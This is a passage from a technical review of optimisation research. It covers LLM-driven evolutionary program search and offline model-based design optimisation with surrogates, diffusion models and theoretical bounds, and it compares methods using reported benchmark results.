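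Performance depends on selecting good examples as well as on the model's knowledge. In *DeltaEvolve* (2026), performance collapsed when the prompt contained randomly chosen earlier programs instead of the best ones, even though the prompt also gave their scores. *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square with its full system, but not with a plain evolutionary loop or by repeatedly prompting a model with only the starting program. Graphcore Research's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of the original paper, also reports that AlphaEvolve performed significantly worse without its evolutionary loop.

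The evidence on whether these searches need extra exploration is mixed. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall. On a harder one, it never found the most elaborate constructions. They also found that runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones, perhaps because weaker models add variety. This effect resembles the benefit of noise in GEO, but they give no figures for it. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses a mixture of models to improve algorithms for cosmology, found that no single model dominated and that lightweight ones could compete.

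*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison of 15 language models, using the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. A model's ability to solve a task without any search partly predicted its final result, while the novelty of its proposals by itself predicted almost nothing. How often the model produced a solution better than the ones in its prompt was a much better predictor. That is partly true by construction, since a search that improves more often will tend to reach a better final result.

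Zhang and colleagues therefore also had a second model make some of the proposals. It was about as good at solving the task directly but worse at improving existing solutions. On a route-planning task and a packing task, results got steadily worse as the second model's share of the proposals grew. Swapping models changes more than the rate of improvement, as they acknowledge, and the study's language models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are well behind today's best. Still, the result suggests that a language model prompted for an improvement needs less added noise than GEO does, because it already produces new candidates.

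A search can reach a better final score without a new idea from the language model. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four such agents. The most common change was adjusting numerical constants, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency, or the use of a new software library, were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted earlier.

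Some gains were also specific to the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on the public tests of programming contests and scored them on the private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

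## How do models trained on a fixed dataset reach better solutions?

GEO, PROTES and AlphaEvolve evaluate the solutions they propose, so a bad guess wastes only one evaluation. But evaluating new solutions is often too expensive. The motor of an electric car has roughly 15 to 25 design variables, and engineers need a heavy computer simulation to assess a single design, as Holly, Silber and colleagues note in *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (2026). A company may want a better motor but have no budget for new tests, only thousands of old designs with known results.

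Researchers call this task offline optimisation. A method receives a fixed dataset of designs with their measured objective values and returns a small batch of new designs, often 128. Nobody evaluates a new design until the method has finished. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search that can run experiments tries uncertain designs to learn from them, while an offline method tends to avoid them because it can't correct a mistake. Most work in this area maximises a score, which is the negative of a cost.

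As the coin-toss example showed, different objectives can fit the same measured values but disagree about untested designs. Every offline method therefore needs a further assumption to choose among those designs.

### Weighting good examples and asking for higher scores

The simplest approach is to train a generative model on the dataset but give more weight to designs with better measured values, as Gili and colleagues did with low-risk portfolios. The weights can't favour a design that is missing from the dataset, so any better design has to come from how the model generalises. If the weights strongly favour the best designs, the model also has effectively almost no data to fit, a problem Brookes and colleagues faced with proteins.

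A model can instead learn how designs vary with their score and then generate designs for a score higher than any in the dataset. Kim and colleagues describe this as sampling from

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) p(y | x),

where x is a design and y the desired score. The first factor, p(x), is the distribution of designs, which a model can infer from examples. The second is the probability that a design has the desired score. Inverse methods learn the left-hand side directly, while forward methods learn the second factor with a surrogate and use it to steer the search.

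Inverse methods have no data for the scores that matter most. If no design in the data distribution scores above 0.6, even a perfect model of that distribution doesn't determine which designs should go with a score of 0.9. The designs the network produces for that score depend on how it happens to extrapolate from lower scores.

*Learning Design-Score Manifold to Guide Diffusion Models for Offline Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to make this continuation more reliable. It trains a diffusion model, ManGO, on pairs of designs and their scores. Generation starts from noise, and each step adjusts both the design and its score, while guidance steers the score towards a target. Some guided outputs beat every training example, whereas unguided outputs have the same range of scores as the training data.

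In their main comparison, Zhou and colleagues set the target to the best score in the benchmark's full dataset, which includes good designs that the training data lack. Someone with a real problem would not know this score, so they also tried other targets on two tasks. The best of 128 outputs was about equally good over a wide range of targets, but the quality of a single output depended more on the target.

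They also removed the best designs from a dataset of superconducting materials and compared ManGO with DDOM, an earlier diffusion model that treats the score as a fixed condition. ManGO's advantage was smaller when they removed more designs and the models had to extrapolate further. On a scale where 1 is the best known design, its lead in the best of 128 outputs was nearly 0.2 with the top 10% removed and somewhat above 0.1 with more removed. With a single output, the two models did about equally well once the top 30% or more was missing.

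*ParetoPilot* (2026) also steers a conditional diffusion model without a separate surrogate, and reports "robust extrapolation". But the diffusion model itself must then predict how designs relate to objective values beyond its data. Distribution inference helps by keeping the search among plausible designs, and *ParetoPilot* acknowledges that its outputs suffer if the underlying model has captured the data distribution badly.

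### When a surrogate overrates distant designs

Forward methods usually fit the surrogate by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Many then search by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest:

x_{t+1} = x_t + η ∇f̂(x_t),

where f̂ is the surrogate and η the step size.

Searching for the highest predicted score selects for the surrogate's errors as well as for quality. Suppose 1,000 designs close to the data have a true score of 10, and the surrogate's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 1,000 designs far from the data have a true score of 5, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the largest of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations. The best prediction is then about 10.3 among the near designs and 11.5 among the distant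 ones. The search therefore returns a design with a true score of 5, even though the surrogate is right on average in both groups.

Optimisation researchers call this objective hacking or reward hacking. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) adds that valid designs often occupy only a narrow part of the space, so gradient ascent can produce designs that are invalid as well as poor.

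Their remedy is to make the surrogate pessimistic where the search is likely to go. During training, they repeatedly start from designs in the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate. They then minimise

α (average prediction at the end points − average prediction on the data) + ½ (average squared error on the data).

The first term lowers the predictions that the search would exploit, and α sets how strongly. If α is too small, the surrogate still overestimates designs far from the data, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the dataset. Without new evaluations, we can't directly find the right value for a particular task. Trabucco and colleagues instead fix how far predictions at the search's end points may exceed those on the data, using one limit for all continuous tasks and another for all discrete ones.

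Zhou and colleagues compared many methods on five tasks from Design-Bench. Two concern the shapes of simulated walking robots (Ant and D'Kitty), one concerns superconductors, and two concern short DNA sequences that should bind to a protein. These are the scores of the best of 128 proposals:

| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
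| Gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| Conservative surrogate | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 |
| DDOM | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.452 | 0.913 | 0.616 |
| ManGO | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.523 | 0.985 | 0.673 |

Gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate produced robots worse than the best ones in the training data. It did very well on the DNA tasks, perhaps because there are only 65,536 sequences of eight letters, which limits how badly a search can fail. The conservative surrogate produced better robots than the ordinary one but scored lower on the superconductors, where the ordinary surrogate was reliable enough to guide the search.

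Taking the best of 128 designs also makes every method look better than it is, because even 128 random designs would have a 72% chance of including at least one from the top 1% of all designs.

### Learning a path from poor designs to good ones

A model can also learn how to turn a poor design into a better one. This requires pairs of poor and good designs, but the dataset contains few good ones. Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ROOT*, produce the missing examples artificially:

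1. They fit 800 Gaussian processes to the dataset, each with slightly different settings. A Gaussian process predicts a design's score from the known scores, relying most on nearby designs.
2. On each fitted function, they start from designs in the dataset and take 100 gradient steps down to get low-scoring designs and 100 steps up to get high-scoring ones.
3. They train a diffusion-like model to turn the low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. It learns from random paths between the two, whose midpoint is on average halfway between the end points.
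4. They apply the trained model to the 128 best designs in the dataset.

Dao and colleagues describe this as translating one distribution into another. But the designs in step 2 score highly only according to the Gaussian processes, so the direction of improvement still comes from surrogates. Far from the data, this kind of Gaussian process predicts a constant, so it gives hardly any direction there.

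The learned path improves on gradient ascent alone. On the eight-letter DNA task, ROOT scored 0.986, compared with 0.770 for gradient ascent on a Gaussian process. The difference was much smaller on Ant, 0.965 against 0.948. The learned path may help because a model trained on 800 functions learns the steps common to most of them, and not the errors of any single one.

ROOT still depends heavily on its starting data. When Dao and colleagues generated the artificial pairs from the worst designs in the Ant dataset instead of the best, ROOT's score fell to 0.545, slightly below that of the best design in the dataset. In another test, ROOT scored 0.909 on Ant when trained on only the worst half of the designs and 0.861 when trained on only the worst tenth.

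Other methods build their paths from real designs in the dataset. Qian and colleagues examined several of them on the Branin function, a standard test problem with two variables and three equally good optima. BONET sorts designs by score, so its sequences jump across the space. GTG connects only neighbours, but its paths wander because nothing makes successive steps go the same way. Here too, surrogates can provide the missing direction. Qian and colleagues add a gradient from a group of surrogates, adjusted for how uncertain their predictions are, and their method had the best average rank among 25 on Design-Bench.

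### How far the outputs must move

Holly and colleagues ask how much a method's outputs must differ from the dataset to improve on it. They study problems with several objectives to minimise, such as a motor's energy losses and its noise, where lowering one may raise another. A design is Pareto-optimal if no other design is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The objective values of all Pareto-optimal designs form the Pareto front, the set of best available trade-offs.

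Let y be the list of a design's costs, and let ℓ(y) be its squared distance from the nearest point on the Pareto front. For a distribution P of cost lists, define

s(P) = E_P[ℓ(Y)],

the average squared distance from the front. Write P_off for the distribution of costs in the dataset and P_alg for the distribution of costs among the generated designs. Both s(P_off) and s(P_alg) are averages of the same function ℓ, so

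s(P_off) − s(P_alg) = E_off[ℓ(Y)] − E_alg[ℓ(Y)] ≤ d_F(P_alg, P_off)

for any integral probability metric d_F that has ℓ among its test functions, because such a metric is the largest difference between the two averages over the whole class. Rearranging gives the lower bound:

s(P_alg) ≥ s(P_off) − d_F(P_alg, P_off).

If the dataset's average squared distance to the front is 0.46 and the generated designs are to average 0.10, the distance d_F between the two distributions must be at least 0.36. A model that perfectly reproduces the data distribution has d_F = 0, so its designs are on average no closer to the front than those in the dataset.

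A model must depart from the data to achieve a better average, but departing from the data doesn't guarantee one. Suppose a single objective has a minimum of 0, every design in the dataset has an objective value of 1, and every generated design has a value of 3. The generated designs are far from the data in the wrong direction, and their average squared distance from the optimum is 9, compared with 1 for the dataset.

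The bound concerns the distribution of objective values, not of designs. In the coin-toss example, a model could draw the number of ones with the correct probabilities but always put all the ones at the front. It could produce only 101 strings, so its total variation distance from the data distribution would be almost 1. But its objective values would have the same distribution as the data's, so it would not have departed from the data in the sense of the bound. Conversely, a program that returned only the best designs in the dataset would have departed in this sense without producing anything new. When Holly and colleagues conclude that improvement requires "out-of-distribution sampling", this means a different distribution of objective values, and the designs could already be in the dataset.

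The bound also applies only to averages. If a model that matches the data distribution generates enough designs, one of them can still be better than the best training example by chance, as in the earlier calculation with fresh draws.

### Holly and colleagues' experiments

Holly and colleagues compared generative and evolutionary methods on standard artificial problems. The generative methods were flow and diffusion models guided towards good trade-offs between objectives. The methods they call evolutionary fit surrogate models to the dataset, then search them with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for several objectives. Neither kind could evaluate new designs, unlike the searches in the previous section, so the comparison is between two ways of using the same data.

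On the ZDT1 problem, the best generative method had an error of 0.29 and the best evolutionary method had an error of 0.01. The error is the average distance from the generated designs to the Pareto front, counting only the objectives on which the designs are worse. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the generated objective values and the dataset's was 0.71 for the generative method and 1.02 for the evolutionary one, so the more accurate method's values were also further from the data. The evolutionary methods had the lower error on all eight problems in the main comparison.

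Earlier evaluations did not show this difference because they relied on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible objective values the generated designs improve on. A few good designs can give a high hypervolume even if the rest are far from the Pareto front. On ZDT2, the generative methods had a higher hypervolume (5.67 against 5.57) but also a higher error (0.18 against 0.05).

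To see what happens when the data are worse, Holly and colleagues repeatedly removed the 10,000 best designs from ZDT datasets and trained the methods on 10,000 of the rest. These are averages over the methods of each kind:

| | First level | Last level |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset's average squared distance from the front | 0.461 | 0.632 |
| Error, generative | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Error, evolutionary | 0.11 | 0.17 |
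| MMD from the data, generative | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| MMD from the data, evolutionary | 0.67 | 0.94 |

The evolutionary methods moved further from the data as the data got worse, while the generative ones did not. Holly and colleagues emphasise that the generative error rose more in absolute terms, by 0.13 compared with 0.06. Proportionally, the evolutionary error rose more, by about 55% compared with 39%. The first column also shows why moving away from the data isn't sufficient. Both kinds of method moved equally far by this measure, but the generative error was three times as large.

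We can't test the lower bound by putting these MMD values into it, because the bound requires the squared distance from the front to be one of the metric's test functions. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD's test functions never exceed 1 in absolute value, while a squared distance can be much larger. Holly and colleagues also modified the MMD to count only deviations in one direction. The values are still a reasonable indicator of how far each method moved.

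Moving away from the data is also risky when the surrogate is wrong. On ZDT4, which is not among the eight problems in the main comparison, the best designs in the dataset had a hypervolume of 5.46, which no method matched. The generative methods reached between 4.91 and 5.03, and the best evolutionary method reached 4.74.

Zhou and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They measured the average distance from points on the Pareto front to the nearest generated design. Across five ZDT problems, this distance was 0.42 times the training data's value for ManGO and 3.59 times for NSGA-II on a surrogate. But they guided ManGO with reference points from the Pareto front, which someone with only a dataset would not have. Holly and colleagues did not test ManGO, so their results may reflect how particular generative methods are guided rather than a limit on all generative methods.

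### When can offline optimisation succeed?

A surrogate can be accurate on average and still be useless for optimisation. A class of functions is PAC learnable if a realistic number of examples is enough to predict well, with high probability, on new examples from the same distribution. Qian and colleagues review results by Balkanski and Singer on convex functions, which have a single valley and are easy to minimise if they can be evaluated. Some classes of convex functions with values between 0 and 1 are PAC learnable, yet no algorithm that sees only a realistic number of samples can guarantee a solution whose value is much less than ½ above the minimum. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. Random samples almost never reveal the part of the grouping needed to find the minimum, but they are enough to predict the function's value at nearly all other points.

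One could require the surrogate to be accurate everywhere, but this is rarely achievable. Qian and colleagues (September 2026) prove that for several kinds of problem it need only be accurate at the points the optimiser visits. For a convex function, suppose gradient descent takes T steps through a region of diameter D, where the true gradient never exceeds G. If the surrogate's gradient is within ζ of the true one at every point visited, the final cost exceeds the minimum by at most

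(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD.

With D = G = 1, 10,000 steps and ζ = 0.01, this is about 0.02. The first term shrinks as the search gets longer, but the second does not.

They prove a similar result for choosing a limited number of items one at a time, when each item adds less value the more items one already has. With exact values, always choosing the item that adds the most value achieves at least 65% of the best possible value for ten items. If the surrogate's estimates are within 1% of the true value for every set it evaluates, the guarantee drops to 59%. If they are within 10%, the guarantee is only 30%, because the errors compound over the ten choices.

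These theorems identify where accuracy matters, but they don't show how to achieve it. The optimiser follows the surrogate and may enter a region without data, where the dataset provides no way to check the surrogate's error. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe the link between the theorems and their method as motivation, not a formal guarantee.

Another approach is to train the surrogate to rank designs instead of predicting their exact scores. The surrogate only needs to put designs in the right order to choose the best one. Suppose three designs have true scores of 1, 2 and 3. A surrogate that predicts 10, 20 and 30 has a large squared error but picks the right design. One that predicts 1, 2.6 and 2.4 has a much smaller error but picks the wrong design. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) uses the ranking approach and reports better results than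 twenty existing methods.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, develop a theory of this approach. Their ranking error is the probability that a surrogate puts a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one. They bound it by the sum of four terms: the ranking error on the training pairs, a penalty for the surrogate's complexity, a penalty for having few data, and a term for the difference between the training pairs and the pairs that matter. If the training loss changes smoothly with the designs, the last term is at most

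L [W(near-optimal designs, better designs in training pairs) + W(other designs, worse designs in training pairs)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance and L limits how fast the loss can change. The first distance can't be smaller than the average distance from a near-optimal design to the nearest training design. More data from the same region reduce the penalty for having few data but not this distance.

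When the best designs are far from the data, offline optimisation can still succeed, but only with an assumption about how the cost depends on the design. In the coin-toss example, a learner that knows each bit contributes separately to the cost can rank 000…0 correctly, although it is far from every training string. Lyu and colleagues conclude that offline optimisation is inherently unreliable in such cases, but their theorem is an upper bound on the error, so it can show that the error is small but not that it is large.

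The argument that ranking designs is better than predicting their values has a similar weakness. It relies on comparing upper bounds on the error of each approach, and a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller error. The bound for predicting values also leaves out the difference between the training data and the designs that matter, and its proof in effect assumes that half of the training designs are already near-optimal.

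Experiments by Lyu and colleagues give more direct evidence. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of designs for the Branin function. The surrogates trained to rank designs made fewer ranking errors than one trained on squared error, but all of them did worse as the test designs got further from the data. Their proposed method concentrates training on pairs that compare the best designs in the dataset with the rest. It beat an ordinary ranking surrogate on four of five Design-Bench tasks, but each time by less than that surrogate's standard deviation between runs.

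### What "generalization beyond training data" refers to

Zhou and colleagues write that ManGO attains "generalization beyond training data". In their experiments, this ability is separate from learning the data distribution. Unguided samples follow the data and have ordinary scores. The better designs appear only when someone supplies a higher target, and whether they really are better depends on whether the learned relation between designs and scores still holds at that target.

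Predicting the scores of designs from a different distribution than the training designs is a supervised learning problem. Statisticians call this covariate shift if the relation between designs and scores stays the same. Unlike the generalisation of a generative model, it has an ordinary error measure, because each new design has a true score to compare with the prediction.

Whether such predictions succeed depends on assumptions about the objective. With ROOT's Gaussian processes, Dao and colleagues assume that similar designs have similar scores, over a distance they choose in advance. Kuba and colleagues assume that the objective is a sum of parts. A neural network also needs assumptions, but they are harder to state.

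In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues removed the best 40% of designs for the Branin function, and ManGO still reconstructed all three optima to within about 5%. The prediction succeeded on a smooth function of two variables, with plenty of data around the missing parts. This gives little reason to expect the same accuracy for a protein because, as Kim and colleagues point out, changing one amino acid can abruptly change its properties.

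Zhou and colleagues also measure how well the scores that ManGO generates agree with the true ones, but they use unguided samples, which resemble the training data. Comparing the generated and true scores of guided samples would be more relevant to a claim about designs beyond the data. A benchmark can supply those true scores, but a motor designer would have to build or simulate the proposed designs to get them.
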